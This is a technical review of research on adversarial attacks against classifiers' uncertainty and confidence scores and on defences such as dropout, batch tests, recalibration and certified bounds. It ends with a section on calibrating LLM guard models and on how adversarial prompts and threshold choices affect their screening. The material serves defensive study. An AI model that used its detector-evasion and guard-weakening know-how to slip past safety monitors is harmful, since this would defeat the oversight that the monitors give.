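Lekhak, Ientilucci and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout*, trained a ResNet-50 on simulated pictures of grenades, landmines, projectiles and rockets. They applied dropout at a rate of 0.1 before the final layer and measured uncertainty as the variance over 100 passes. They report how this uncertainty behaved under attack for a single picture of a grenade, whose label changed under every attack in the table.

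| Version of the grenade picture | Variance |
|---|---|
| Clean | 0.222 |
| FGSM, budget 0.001 | 0.278 |
| FGSM, budget 0.01 | 0.434 |
| FGSM, budget 0.05 | 0.555 |
| PGD, budget 0.02 | 2.454 |
| PGD, budget 0.03 | 5.614 |

The variance rises with the strength of the attack, and PGD produces the clearest signal. Feng and colleagues found the reverse, probably because the two teams measured different quantities. The variance of a probability cannot exceed 0.25, so a value of 5.614 must come from raw scores such as logits. The formula above then applies, since dropout acts just before the final layer. If an attack makes every feature five times larger, the variance grows 25-fold, which would account for almost all of the rise from 0.222 to 5.614. The gap between the class scores also grows fivefold, so the passes agree on the label as much as before and the softmax is more confident. The variance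 may therefore reflect the size of the logits rather than uncertainty about the label.

Large logits might still help detect an attacker who isn't trying to hide, but the threshold would be hard to set. One noisy but correctly classified training picture had a variance of 0.839, so any threshold low enough to catch the FGSM pictures would also flag it. Lekhak and colleagues report no detection rate or false-alarm rate. They call the work a proof of concept and acknowledge that it may not catch every kind of attack.

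*Probabilistic Segmentation for Robust Field of View Estimation* (Hallyburton, Hunt and colleagues, 2025) describes a network for LiDAR, a sensor that maps a vehicle's surroundings with laser pulses. The network takes a view from above and marks each grid cell as visible to the sensor or hidden. Vehicles that share data need this map to tell whether an object missing from one sensor's data is hidden behind something or whether an attacker has removed it. The attacker adds up to 150 false points to the scan, either in clusters or scattered over the area.

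When the network had trained only on genuine scans, false points made its map wrong and made the dropout passes disagree much more than usual. Hallyburton and colleagues propose raising an alarm when the disagreement in a cell exceeds a threshold. They show the effect in uncertainty maps but give no detection or false-alarm rates.

The attacker did not use the network's gradients and placed the false points without regard to the detector. Scattered false points are closer to heavy sensor noise than to a PGD perturbation, and a network may well give high uncertainty scores to noise that was absent from its training data. Hallyburton and colleagues warn that an adaptive attacker could get past simple filters that remove suspicious points, for example by shaping false points like real objects, but they don't test their own dropout detector against such an attacker. Training on false points is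 the better-tested protection in their paper. It kept the map accurate under the same kinds of attack, with or without dropout.

### Testing batches instead of single inputs

Detectors for single inputs are hard to build because any reliable detector could be turned into a robust classifier, as Tramèr showed in a 2022 result cited by Feng and colleagues. Suppose a detector accepts every clean image and rejects every misclassified image within a distance ε of a clean one. If an attacker moves a clean image by at most ε/2, we can search everything within ε/2 of the altered image for one that the detector accepts. The clean original is in that region, so the search must find something. Whatever it finds lies within ε of the original and was accepted, so its label is correct.

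The search would take far too long in practice, but the argument shows that perfect detection is a strong claim. On CIFAR-10, a perfect detector for perturbations of up to 16/255 would imply a classifier that resists every perturbation of up to 8/255. The best known robust accuracy at 8/255 is about 74%.

A detector can avoid this difficulty by judging many inputs together. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a batch of recent inputs differs from a reference set of clean ones, without using dropout. It combines two statistics based on the features in the classifier's second-to-last layer. The first compares how widely the features spread across each set of images. The second compares how the features respond when random noise is added to every image, since attacked images often lie near a class boundary and their features respond less steadily.

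To set the threshold, the test pools the clean and new images, splits them at random many times and recomputes the combined statistic for each split. If the value for the real split exceeds 95% of the random ones, the test raises an alarm. This limits false alarms to about 5% of clean batches, as long as clean inputs still resemble the reference set. A harmless change, such as a new type of camera, could also trigger an alarm.

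Zhou and colleagues tested an attacker who knows about the detector. The attack raises the classifier's loss while keeping the test statistic low. The table shows the share of batches detected on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 4/255 when every image in the batch is attacked.

| Images in the batch | Full test, ordinary PGD | Full test, attacker knows | Feature spread alone, attacker knows |
|---|---|---|---|
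| 10 | 100% | 81.8% | 18.6% |
| 20 | 100% | 99.8% | 32.6% |
| 50 | 100% | 100% | 61.4% |

Feature spread alone detected every batch of ordinary PGD images, but its detection rate fell to 18.6% under an adaptive attack. The response to noise was harder to hide, and the two statistics together remained effective. This is much stronger evidence than that in the landmine and LiDAR papers.

An attacker can also avoid detection by sending fewer attacked inputs. With ordinary PGD and batches of 50 images, the full test detected 90% of batches containing 20 attacked images, but only 35% of those containing 10. An attacker who also knew the test would presumably evade detection more often. Larger batches improve detection but delay the alarm. The method therefore suits an online service that an attacker has to query many times. It is of little use in a car that encounters one altered road sign, because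 the alarm applies to a whole batch and cannot identify which input caused it.

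## Attacks on the confidence score and what protects it

An attacker can do harm by changing a classifier's confidence score without changing the label it predicts. Many systems act on the label only if the confidence is above a threshold, and send every other case to a person. Moving the score across the threshold therefore changes who makes the decision.

For example, a hospital's network might label 1,000 scans and get 950 right. The hospital accepts the 900 most confident answers and sends the other 100 scans to a radiologist. If those 100 include 40 of the 50 errors, only 10 errors get through. An attacker could then raise the network's confidence on those 40 scans and lower it on 40 correctly labelled scans among the accepted 900. The radiologist would still receive 100 scans and the network would still be 95% accurate, but all 50 errors would get through.

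A hospital that monitored only accuracy and workload would not notice the attack. Monitoring calibration as well would help, but it also creates a new vulnerability. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto et al., 2024) points out that an attacker could deliberately worsen the calibration so that the operator takes the system out of service.

### How ACE reverses the ranking

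Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, built an attack that does what the hospital's attacker did. They call it ACE, for attack on confidence estimation. For each image it takes these steps:

1. Compute how the confidence in the predicted label changes with each pixel value.
2. If the label is right, move every pixel value by ε in the direction that lowers the confidence. If it is wrong, move every value the other way.
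3. If the label changes, halve ε and try again, up to 15 times.

ACE needs the true labels, but an attacker could estimate them with another accurate classifier. ACE can succeed with very small perturbations because no image has to cross a decision boundary.

Galil and El-Yaniv measure the damage by accepting the most confident answer, then the two most confident, and so on through all the images, and averaging the error rates. One of their networks, EfficientNetB0, misclassifies 22.3% of the 50,000 test photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Accepting its answers in random order would give an average error of 22.3%. In the worst order, all the wrong answers come first. If r is the network's error rate and c the share of answers accepted, the error is 100% until the wrong answers run out and r/c after that, which averages to

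r + r · ln(1/r)

The figure for EfficientNetB0 is 55.8%. The table gives the average error for several networks at two values of ε, measured on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The black-box attacker sees only the predicted labels and builds the perturbations on other networks.

| Network | No attack | Black-box, 0.005 | White-box, 0.0005 | White-box, 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetB0 | 6.9% | 18.5% | 29.2% | 55.3% |
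| ResNet50 | 7.0% | 43.7% | 26.9% | 55.5% |
| Average of five ResNet50s | 6.4% | 27.9% | 15.5% | 52.3% |
| MobileNetV2 | 9.0% | 23.7% | 37.7% | 62.5% |
| MobileNetV2, Monte Carlo dropout | 9.5% | 21.3% | 34.3% | 62.3% |
| VGG16 | 8.1% | 20.8% | 36.2% | 57.2% |
| VGG16, Monte Carlo dropout | 8.6% | 18.9% | 33.4% | 50.3% |

With a perturbation budget of 0.005 (about 1.3/255), the white-box attack ACE changed EfficientNetB0's confidence scores so that ranking its answers by confidence gave almost the worst possible order. A user who accepted only the most confident 20% of answers would have received almost all wrong ones. On average, ACE used only about half of the budget because larger steps would have changed the predicted label.

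The black-box attack did the most damage to ResNet50, probably because the attacker's networks were ten other ResNet50s. Averaging five networks helped considerably against that attack and the smaller white-box attack, but barely helped against the larger white-box attack, at 0.005.

Monte Carlo dropout, with 30 passes and predictive entropy as the uncertainty score, made little difference. It ranked clean images slightly worse than the ordinary softmax confidence did and attacked images slightly better. A white-box attacker can ignore the dropout and attack a single pass with all units active, or target the entropy of several passes, and can try both. Ignoring the dropout mostly worked best. VGG16 with ten passes was an exception. According to Galil and El-Yaniv's detailed results, its average error was 40.8% when the attacker ignored the dropout and 52.1% when the attacker targeted the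 entropy of the ten passes.

### The largest calibration error an attack can cause

ACE damages the ranking of the answers. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, studied the damage to calibration, using four attacks that keep the predicted label fixed:

- The underconfidence attack narrows the difference between the probabilities of the predicted class and its strongest rival.
- The overconfidence attack raises the probability of the predicted class.
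- The maximum miscalibration attack lowers the confidence of correct answers and raises that of wrong ones.
- The random confidence attack picks a random target for each input and moves the confidence towards it, so the scores look plausible but mean little.

No such attack can raise the expected calibration error (ECE) above 1 − q/K, where q is the accuracy and K the number of classes. The confidence is the largest of K probabilities that add up to one, so it is never below 1/K. A correct answer can therefore differ from its confidence by at most 1 − 1/K, and a wrong answer by at most 1. Errors in opposite directions may cancel within a bin, but they can't add up to more than the sum of the individual errors. Weighting the two limits by the shares of correct and wrong answers gives

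q · (1 − 1/K) + (1 − q) = 1 − q/K

For a two-class classifier with 90% accuracy, the worst attack leaves every correct answer at 50% confidence and every wrong answer at 100%. The correct answers then contribute 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 to the expected calibration error (ECE) and the wrong answers contribute 0.10, for a total of 0.55, while accuracy stays at 90%. With ten classes and the same accuracy, the bound is 0.91.

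Obadinma and colleagues tested the attacks on German traffic signs from 43 classes, using a ResNet-50 with 97.2% accuracy and a vision transformer with 94.7%. The attacker could query the networks but had no access to their weights.

| Attack | ResNet-50, ECE | ResNet-50, average confidence | Transformer, ECE | Transformer, average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9% | 98.0% | 4.0% | 92.2% |
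| Underconfidence | 39.6% | 59.1% | 45.9% | 49.8% |
| Overconfidence | 2.9% | 99.8% | 2.9% | 97.6% |
| Maximum miscalibration | 41.9% | 59.7% | 51.9% | 50.9% |
| Random confidence | 39.9% | 59.9% | 45.4% | 53.8% |

Each attack except the overconfidence attack needed a median of only about 100 queries per image. The overconfidence attack hardly changed the ECE, because most answers deserved high confidence anyway. It even improved the transformer's calibration, since the transformer had been slightly underconfident. The attack can still be dangerous. If a car brakes without delay only for signs it classifies with high confidence, the danger comes from the few wrong answers that now carry high confidence, and these barely affect the ECE because it averages over all signs.

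The bound for the ResNet-50 is 97.7%, but the attack reached only 41.9%. Obadinma and colleagues attribute such shortfalls to the limited number of attack steps. The attack's loss function probably contributes too, because it reaches its minimum as soon as the two leading classes tie, when each may still have a probability of nearly 50%. If every correct answer ended in such a tie and every wrong answer ended with 100% confidence, the ECE would be 51.4% for the ResNet-50 and 52.7% for the transformer. The transformer's measured ECE was close to this, at 51.9%.

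A different loss can push the confidence lower. In *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack*, Cheng, Modi and colleagues (2025) minimise the cross-entropy for the correct label plus λ times the cross-entropy for a uniform distribution. With ten classes and λ = 5, this loss is lowest when the network assigns 25% to the correct class and 8.3% to each of the others. In their example, a network's confidence in a photograph of a Samoyed dog fell from 40.1% to 2.3%, while the predicted label stayed correct.

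Lowering the confidence takes fewer queries than raising it. For traffic signs that the ResNet-50 classified with about 90% confidence, lowering the confidence by ten points or more took a median of 8 queries, while raising it to about 99% took 63. The shape of the softmax explains part of this. In the two-class formula, going from 90% to 80% narrows the logit gap from 2.2 to 1.4, while going to 99% widens it to 4.6.

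Detectors built for label-changing attacks are less reliable against attacks on the confidence score. One detector scored an AUC of 0.99 on ordinary black-box attacks on traffic signs, but 0.83 on underconfidence attacks and 0.50, no better than chance, on overconfidence attacks. It scored 0.95 and 0.99 on the white-box versions of those two attacks.

### Recalibration after an attack

Obadinma and colleagues then applied the maximum miscalibration attack to networks with various forms of protection. These are the results for the ResNet-50 on traffic signs:

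| Protection | Accuracy | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.2% | 1.9% | 41.9% |
| Temperature scaling | 97.2% | 1.9% | 39.6% |
| Temperature scaling for several domains | 97.2% | 2.8% | 46.8% |
| Splines | 97.2% | 1.8% | 12.9% |
| Compression scaling | 97.2% | 1.9% | 9.7% |
| Adversarial Attack against Attackers (AAA) | 97.2% | 2.3% | 7.1% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 96.2% | 1.7% | 16.0% |
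| Adversarial training with calibration attacks | 96.8% | 2.0% | 32.4% |

Temperature scaling gives almost no protection. If an attack brings the top two classes to a tie, their logits are equal, and dividing them by any temperature leaves them equal, so the confidence stays at or below 50%.

The better scores need careful interpretation, because both splines and compression scaling can lower the ECE without making the confidence more informative. Splines fit a smooth curve that converts the network's confidence into a calibrated one. Compression scaling, which Obadinma and colleagues designed for these attacks, moves low confidences up into a narrower, higher range. A network that gave 97.2% confidence for every sign would have an ECE of zero on this test set, even under any attack that preserves the labels, but its confidence would be useless for deciding which signs need a second look.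 Compression scaling has part of this effect because it makes the confidences more alike. If it keeps the order of the scores, any wrong answers that the attack has ranked above right ones stay above them.

AAA alters the scores that a network returns in order to mislead attackers who rely on querying it. An attacker with the weights could use the unaltered scores, so the 7.1% is weak evidence about white-box attacks.

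Plain adversarial training did better than training on the calibration attacks. On CIFAR-100, three robust networks from RobustBench had ECEs of 21% to 25% after the attack, compared with 61% for an undefended ResNet-50. Obadinma and colleagues still consider these networks unsuitable where calibration matters, because their ECE was already 14% to 19% on clean images. That objection may be too strong, since adjusting the softmax temperature often corrects a trained network's calibration. But a temperature below one would also make the confidence more sensitive to changes in the logits, so the attack would have to be rerun afterwards.

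### Dropout and ensembles when the attacker wants certainty

*Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) tested attacks that lower the uncertainty of every input, whether the predicted label is right or wrong, so the attacker needs no true labels. Most of the tests used CIFAR-10, budgets of up to 8/255 and 150 steps of PGD, each averaged over 30 dropout masks.

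One attack minimised the variance between passes directly. Another, the stabilising attack, raised the average probability of the class the network already predicted, and it worked better on both the variance and the entropy. Raising the average can reduce the variance because probabilities cannot exceed one. If a class's probability averages m over the passes, its variance is at most m(1 − m), so an average of 99.9% limits the variance to at most 0.001. Galil and El-Yaniv found a similar pattern on MobileNetV2, with dropout variance as the uncertainty score and a budget of 0.005. Attacking the softmax confidence raised the average error to 62.4%, compared with 45.3% for attacking the variance.

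Ledda and colleagues found Monte Carlo dropout the most resistant method and ensembles of five networks the least. At a perturbation size of 8/255, the variance fell to around 10⁻⁴ for networks trained with dropout and 10⁻⁶ for ensembles. These correspond to standard deviations of about 1 and 0.1 percentage points, so a user would see nearly identical predictions across passes or networks in either case.

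The ranking conflicts with ACE, which found ensembles more resistant than single networks and gave dropout only a slight advantage. Ledda and colleagues looked mainly at how low the uncertainty could go, while ACE measured whether right and wrong answers changed places. ACE's attack also took only one step, and an ensemble that resists one step may fail after 150. Neither study supports relying on dropout for protection.

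The stabilising attack also made unfamiliar images look familiar. Ledda and colleagues mixed 600 CIFAR-10 images with 900 from CIFAR-100, whose classes the networks had never seen, and attacked only the CIFAR-100 images. Without an attack, all the methods rejected unfamiliar images first, but they began to reject familiar ones first as the perturbations grew.

They also tested DUQ, which makes one forward pass and measures uncertainty as the distance from the features to the nearest class centre. An attack that changes DUQ's label by moving an image's features towards the wrong class centre also lowers the uncertainty, with no extra perturbation.

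In a further test, a network labelled every pixel of a photograph. Minimising the variance left high uncertainty along the edges of objects, where the label changes abruptly. Forcing every pixel into the most common class, usually the background, removed the uncertainty there too. This attack does change labels, but it could show an operator an empty scene with no sign of uncertainty.

### Why adversarial training narrows the range

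The same group later asked whether ordinary adversarial training protects the uncertainty as well as the label. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, 2024) defines an input's uncertainty span as the difference between the highest and lowest entropy an attacker can produce within the budget.

Their theory covers two classes. Let z be the true probability of class A for a given input, which may be ambiguous. Ordinary training with unlimited data leads the network to report z. In adversarial training, the attacker can shift the network's probability by some amount β against whichever label is correct. If α is the probability that the network reports for class A on the unattacked input, the loss is

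−z · log(α − β) − (1 − z) · log(1 − α − β)

Setting its derivative with respect to α to zero gives

α = z − β(2z − 1)

The distance between α and one half is therefore 1 − 2β times the distance between z and one half. For z = 0.95 and β = 0.2, the network outputs a confidence of 77% instead of 95%. An attacker can lower this to 57%, which doesn't change the label, or raise it to 97%.

Ledda and colleagues conclude that if fewer inputs can reach a two-class network's decision boundary, fewer can reach the highest entropy, because entropy peaks at that boundary. They also conclude that because a robust network starts with higher entropy, an attacker has to reduce it further to reach any given level of false certainty.

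The first point is sound. The second is weaker, because a higher starting point also leaves more room to fall. The theory takes β as given, so it better explains why robust networks are underconfident than why the span is narrow.

Their experiments cover 23 robust networks from RobustBench, attacked with 150 steps of PGD at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The table uses RobustBench's names for four of the CIFAR-10 networks. The last three columns give accuracy minus confidence in percentage points, so positive numbers mean underconfidence.

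| Network | Robust accuracy | Average span | Clean | Confidence lowered | Confidence raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engstrom2019 | 49.3% | 0.82 | 9 | 22 | −6 |
| Xu2023 | 63.9% | 0.92 | 15 | 33 | 4 |
| Wang2023, larger version | 70.7% | 0.37 | 27 | 39 | 20 |
| Addepalli2022 | 52.5% | 0.34 | 39 | 44 | 29 |

On clean images, 21 of the 23 networks were underconfident. Even after an attack that raised their confidence, 14 were still not overconfident overall.

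Robust accuracy and a narrow span are only loosely related. Addepalli2022 had nearly the narrowest span on CIFAR-10 but one of the lowest robust accuracies. Its average confidence on clean images was only about 47%, although it classified 86% of them correctly, so a narrow span can come from flat probabilities. Dividing any network's logits by a very large temperature would bring its span close to zero without making it more robust. A fair comparison would therefore require recalibrating every network first, which Ledda and colleagues did not do. They warn that the narrowest span of all, for the Stable Neural ODE network, is unreliable because that network masks its gradients.

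The study includes no undefended networks, but Emde and colleagues provide a direct comparison. They extended ACE to four attacks that leave the predicted label unchanged and raise or lower the probability of either the true or the predicted class. The table shows calibration error, measured with equal numbers of predictions in each bin.

| Attack | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, adversarially trained | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, adversarially trained |
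|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7% | 9.0% | 3.1% | 20.7% |
| Lower the true class | 47.2% | 11.6% | 18.8% | 23.5% |
| Raise the true class | 1.1% | 7.4% | 2.5% | 21.8% |
| Lower the predicted class | 25.2% | 13.5% | 11.9% | 25.6% |
| Raise the predicted class | 23.7% | 0.9% | 5.2% | 11.9% |

The perturbation budget was 2/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, adversarial training reduced the worst error from 47.2% to 13.5%. One attack corrected the robust network's underconfidence and left it almost perfectly calibrated.

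On CIFAR-10, the robust network's error changed less than the ordinary network's but was higher in every row. The ordinary network's 18.8% is probably too low. Its labels should be easy to flip at 8/255, so an attacker should be able to bring nearly every image close to the boundary, as the traffic-sign attacks did. The attack may have overshot the boundary and used smaller changes instead.

Adversarial training protects the confidence score only if the training attack is strong enough. Galil and El-Yaniv tested an EfficientNetB0 adversarially trained with a method for improving ordinary image recognition, and concluded that it gained no significant robustness to ACE. This understates its robustness to the smallest perturbations. At a white-box budget of 0.0005, its average error was 14.5%, half that of the ordinary network, but at 0.005 it was 57.0%, slightly worse than the ordinary network's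 55.3%.

Adversarial training also helps protect the confidence score on unfamiliar inputs. Ledda and colleagues mixed CIFAR-10 images with images from ten unfamiliar CIFAR-100 classes, then perturbed the unfamiliar images to lower the networks' uncertainty about them. With a perturbation size of 8/255, the larger Wang2023 network's AUC for telling the two kinds of image apart fell from 0.84 to 0.67. Four of the other five networks also stayed well above chance, but Xu2023 fell from 0.84 to 0.35.

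### Training that targets the confidence

Emde and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Grabinski and colleagues for the finding that robust networks are better calibrated than ordinary ones. Emde and colleagues' own results on clean CIFAR-10 images show the opposite, with a calibration error of 20.7% for robust networks and 3.1% for ordinary ones. Both findings can be true because calibration depends on the test data. Robust networks are less confident, which improves calibration on inputs that ordinary networks confidently misclassify but worsens it on clean images that ordinary networks classify confidently and correctly.

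Within a single network, calibration and robustness seem to go together. According to Emde and colleagues, Qin and colleagues found in 2021 that inputs on which a network's confidence is poorly calibrated are easier to attack, and used this connection to improve calibration. A developer could also look for the least trustworthy confidence scores by measuring the smallest perturbation that flips each input's label.

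Stutz and colleagues took a different approach in 2020 with confidence-calibrated adversarial training. According to Cheng and colleagues, the method trains the network to give adversarial images low confidence, so that a threshold can filter them out. Ordinary adversarial training instead trains the network to label these images correctly with high confidence.

Training a network to respond to perturbations with low confidence is useful against an attacker who wants a wrong answer accepted, but it may help one who wants to overload the human reviewers. Cheng and colleagues similarly criticize the method for addressing overconfidence but often neglecting underconfidence. They propose adding their own low-confidence images, with the correct labels, to the training data.

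### Certified bounds on calibration

Every result so far depends on how well someone ran an attack. A certificate is a mathematical bound that holds for every perturbation within the budget, including those that nobody has tried. Emde and colleagues extended certificates from labels to calibration, using randomised smoothing. This method adds Gaussian noise to the input many times and averages the network's outputs. The averaging limits how fast the result can change. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise and p the average probability of a class, then a perturbation of l2 length R keeps that probability between

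Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + R/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For p = 0.9, σ = 0.5 and R = 0.25, the range is 78% to 96%. In practice p is itself an estimate. Emde and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image and accepted a 0.1% chance of error.

They first bounded the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one). They considered only predictions whose label the method can certify, so an attack cannot change which answers are right. In the worst case, every correct answer has the lowest confidence in its range and every wrong answer has the highest. A correct answer with the range above would contribute at most (1 − 0.78)², or about 0.05, and a wrong one 0.96², or about 0.92. The average of these worst-case terms is an exact upper limit on the Brier score.

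The expected calibration error (ECE) is harder to bound because answers share bins. In an invented example with bins ten points wide, a correct answer can have any confidence from 62% to 72%, and a wrong one can have any confidence from 62% to 68%.

| Confidence of the correct answer | Confidence of the wrong answer | Bins | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | 68% | the same | 15.0% |
| 71% | 68% | different | 48.5% |

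The first row has the worst Brier score, but the two errors partly cancel in the shared bin. In the second row, the attacker has made the correct answer more confident, which looks like an improvement, but the ECE is three times as high. To maximise the ECE, an attacker therefore has to choose both the confidences and the bins. Emde and colleagues write this as an optimisation problem with integer variables for the bins and search numerically for a good solution.

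The search may miss the worst case, so its result is an estimate, not a guarantee. The table gives this estimate on CIFAR-10 for smoothed networks with similar certified accuracy (the share of images they provably classify correctly at that l2 distance).

| l2 distance | Certified accuracy | Worst ECE found, adversarial training | Worst ECE found, best calibration training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86% | 10.9% | 10.0% |
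| 0.20 | 74–78% | 27.8% | 27.1% |
| 0.50 | 56–59% | 49.3% | 41.3% |
| 1.00 | 35–38% | 56.4% | 47.1% |

Calibration training is a variant of adversarial training that searches for perturbations that worsen the Brier score or the ECE instead of the cross-entropy. It helps mainly at larger perturbation distances, and on ImageNet it gained only one or two points. At the standard l2 budget of 0.5, an ECE of 41% would still make the confidence score useless for a referral threshold.

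### CalCErt and medical images

Smoothing requires many passes per image and usually a network trained with noise. Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, propose a cheaper method for medical classifiers that are already trained. It treats each confidence bin separately. If an attack changes the images by an l2 distance of at most R, the calibration error of bin k should be no more than

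clean error + √( ln(2/0.05) / (2m) ) + Lₖ · R

The clean error comes from a validation set. The middle term allows for a small sample. It is 13.6 percentage points when m, the number of images in the bin, is 100, and 4.3 when m is 1,000. In the last term, Lₖ is the fastest rate at which the confidence of any image in the bin can change. The method leaves out images near the edge of a bin because an attack might move them into the next one.

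Fillioux and colleagues tested the bound on 11 sets of medical images, including blood cells, skin and retinas, with R = 0.1. On the eight sets whose test images resembled the validation images, the bound held in 90% to 99% of bins for vision transformers of three sizes. Bounds from two simpler methods, which used the calibration error on noisy or attacked validation images, mostly held in fewer than half of the bins. On the other three sets, whose test images differed more from the validation images, the bound held less often, and for a ResNet-18 under PGD it held in only 23% of bins.

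A true guarantee would hold in every bin, apart from the small chance of a sampling error. CalCErt falls short for two reasons:

- **The rate of change is an estimate.** Fillioux and colleagues use the gradient at the original image, but the confidence may change faster a short distance away. A network with very large logits has almost no gradient at most images, so it would receive a small last term however easy it was to attack.
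- **The sampling term does not cover changed labels.** It allows for the difference between the accuracy on a sample and the accuracy on similar images. An attack can lower the accuracy by much more, and nothing else in the formula accounts for that.

The bound is also loose. For the smallest transformer under PGD, it differed from the measured calibration error by 32 percentage points on average. Fillioux and colleagues call the work an exploratory first step. They tested the bound only with random noise and standard attacks on the label, so it is unknown how often it would fail under an attack on the confidence score, such as ACE.

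## Confidence scores of guard models for language systems

A service that screens chatbot conversations with a guard model may want to block text that is very probably harmful and send doubtful cases to a person. Most guards' confidence scores are too poorly calibrated for this, especially on inputs unlike their training data. Recalibration can correct the scores, but it doesn't make the guard better at telling harmful text from harmless text.

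### How two logits become a probability

Developers usually build a guard by fine-tuning a general language model. According to *ExpGuard* (2026), Llama Guard 3 comes from Llama 3.1, WildGuard from Mistral and ShieldGemma from Gemma 2. To turn such a model's output into a probability, Liu and colleagues apply the softmax to the logits of the two verdict tokens alone:

p(unsafe) = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_safe) + exp(z_unsafe))

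If "unsafe" has a logit of 14 and "safe" a logit of 11, the gap of 3 gives "unsafe" a probability of 95% in a softmax over the two tokens. This calculation ignores all other tokens. If a third token had a logit of 16, a softmax over all three would give "unsafe" only 12%, and the guard would most likely begin its answer with something other than a verdict. The two-token probability would still be 95%, so testers should check that the verdict tokens hold most of the total probability.

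Suppose a service blocks every prompt with an unsafe probability above 90%. In terms of logits, it blocks every prompt with a gap above ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. If the service now raises the temperature from 1 to 2, the same gap gives a probability of 75%. Moving the threshold to 75% therefore blocks exactly the same prompts:

| Logit gap, "unsafe" minus "safe" | Temperature 1, threshold 90% | Temperature 2, threshold 75% |
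|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73%, passes | 62%, passes |
| 2 | 88%, passes | 73%, passes |
| 3 | 95%, blocked | 82%, blocked |
| 5 | 99%, blocked | 92%, blocked |

For any temperature T and old threshold τ, the new threshold τ′ satisfies

τ′ / (1 − τ′) = (τ / (1 − τ))^(1/T)

An attacker has to bring the gap below 2.2 in either case. Changing the temperature can still mislead a tester, as it did with the overconfident text classifiers that only seemed robust. It can also weaken the guard if the service does not adjust the threshold. With the temperature at 2 and the threshold still at 90%, the guard would let through the prompt with a gap of 3.

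### Nine guard models from 2023 and 2024

Liu and colleagues measured the calibration of nine guard models on twelve datasets. WildGuard had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) for prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest for responses, at 11.4%. A single guard's ECE could vary widely between datasets. The first Llama Guard's was 9.0% on one set of prompts and 68.1% on another.

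Most predictions by Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had a confidence above 90%. The three versions of Llama Guard missed harmful text more often than they flagged harmless text. On one set of prompts, Llama Guard 3 missed 43.3% of the harmful prompts and flagged 2.4% of the harmless ones.

Liu and colleagues also tested adversarial prompts, which attackers design to get past a chatbot's safety training. The ECE ranged from 34.9% to 69.3% across the six guards that can classify prompts. WildGuard had the lowest, along with an F1 score of 92.8%. (F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of flagged prompts that are harmful and the share of harmful prompts that the guard flags.)

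If WildGuard's F1 and ECE come from the same predictions, its main fault on these prompts was underconfidence, although Liu and colleagues attribute high ECEs under attack to overconfidence. An F1 of 92.8% means about 155 errors for every 1,000 correctly flagged prompts, so at most 13% of the answers were wrong. Even if WildGuard had 100% confidence in every wrong answer, those answers would add at most 13 points to the ECE. At least 21 points must therefore come from correct answers with too little confidence, which means that confidence in correct answers averaged 75% at most.

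Temperature scaling improved calibration only slightly. Liu and colleagues fitted one temperature per guard on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts, and used it on all the other datasets. Llama Guard's average expected calibration error (ECE) on prompts fell from 28.5% to 26.3%. The choice of fitting data was part of the problem. On prompts from WildGuardMix, the XSTest temperature lowered Llama Guard's ECE from 28.6% to 26.0%, while a temperature fitted on 100 WildGuardMix examples lowered it to 19.9%.

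Temperature scaling cannot calibrate a two-class guard model on a set of prompts where it is usually wrong. The model's confidence in its predicted class is always at least 50%, so if it classifies only 30% of the prompts correctly, its expected calibration error (ECE) on that set is at least 20%.

### Correcting a lean towards one answer

Contextual calibration needs no labelled examples. The tester gives the guard an input with no content, such as a single space, and records the two probabilities. For every real input, the tester then divides each probability by its value for the blank input and rescales the results to add up to one. This subtracts the blank input's logit gap from each real input's logit gap.

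Llama Guard 2 gives a blank prompt a 98.9% probability of being safe, so contextual calibration multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by about 90. A prompt that scored 10% unsafe before calibration scores 91% after it. Unlike temperature scaling, contextual calibration can therefore change the label at a fixed threshold of 50%.

On average, the method lowered the ECE on prompts for every guard except WildGuard. But two of the seven prompt datasets contain only harmful prompts, and on those a guard's score improves if it just flags more. The last column of the table excludes these two datasets.

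| Guard | Blank prompt scored "safe" | ECE before → after, all seven datasets | ECE before → after, five mixed datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 75.5% | 28.5% → 25.8% | 19.7% → 17.8% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 98.9% | 22.9% → 20.0% | 20.7% → 22.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 90.5% | 16.1% → 15.4% | 19.2% → 19.9% |
| Aegis Guard, defensive | 29.4% | 22.7% → 21.7% | 19.7% → 15.2% |
| Aegis Guard, permissive | 53.1% | 22.0% → 21.8% | 15.5% → 15.7% |
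| WildGuard | 99.5% | 14.4% → 24.1% | 18.1% → 33.7% |

Only two of the five gains remain. Liu and colleagues overstate the method's effectiveness for prompts when they call it impressive. The problem is clearest with WildGuard, which after the shift flags any prompt it originally rated more than 0.5% likely to be unsafe. Its ECE fell to 0.2% and 0.1% on the two datasets that contain only harmful prompts, but rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's moderation dataset, where most prompts are harmless.

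The direction of the shift also explains the results on adversarial prompts. Contextual calibration lowered the ECE of the five guards that it pushed towards "unsafe"; WildGuard's fell from 34.9% to 26.2%. It raised the ECE of the defensive Aegis Guard, which it pushed towards "safe", from 40.4% to 54.5%. On responses, it worsened the calibration of seven of the nine guards, and MD-Judge's ECE rose from 11.4% to 33.3%.

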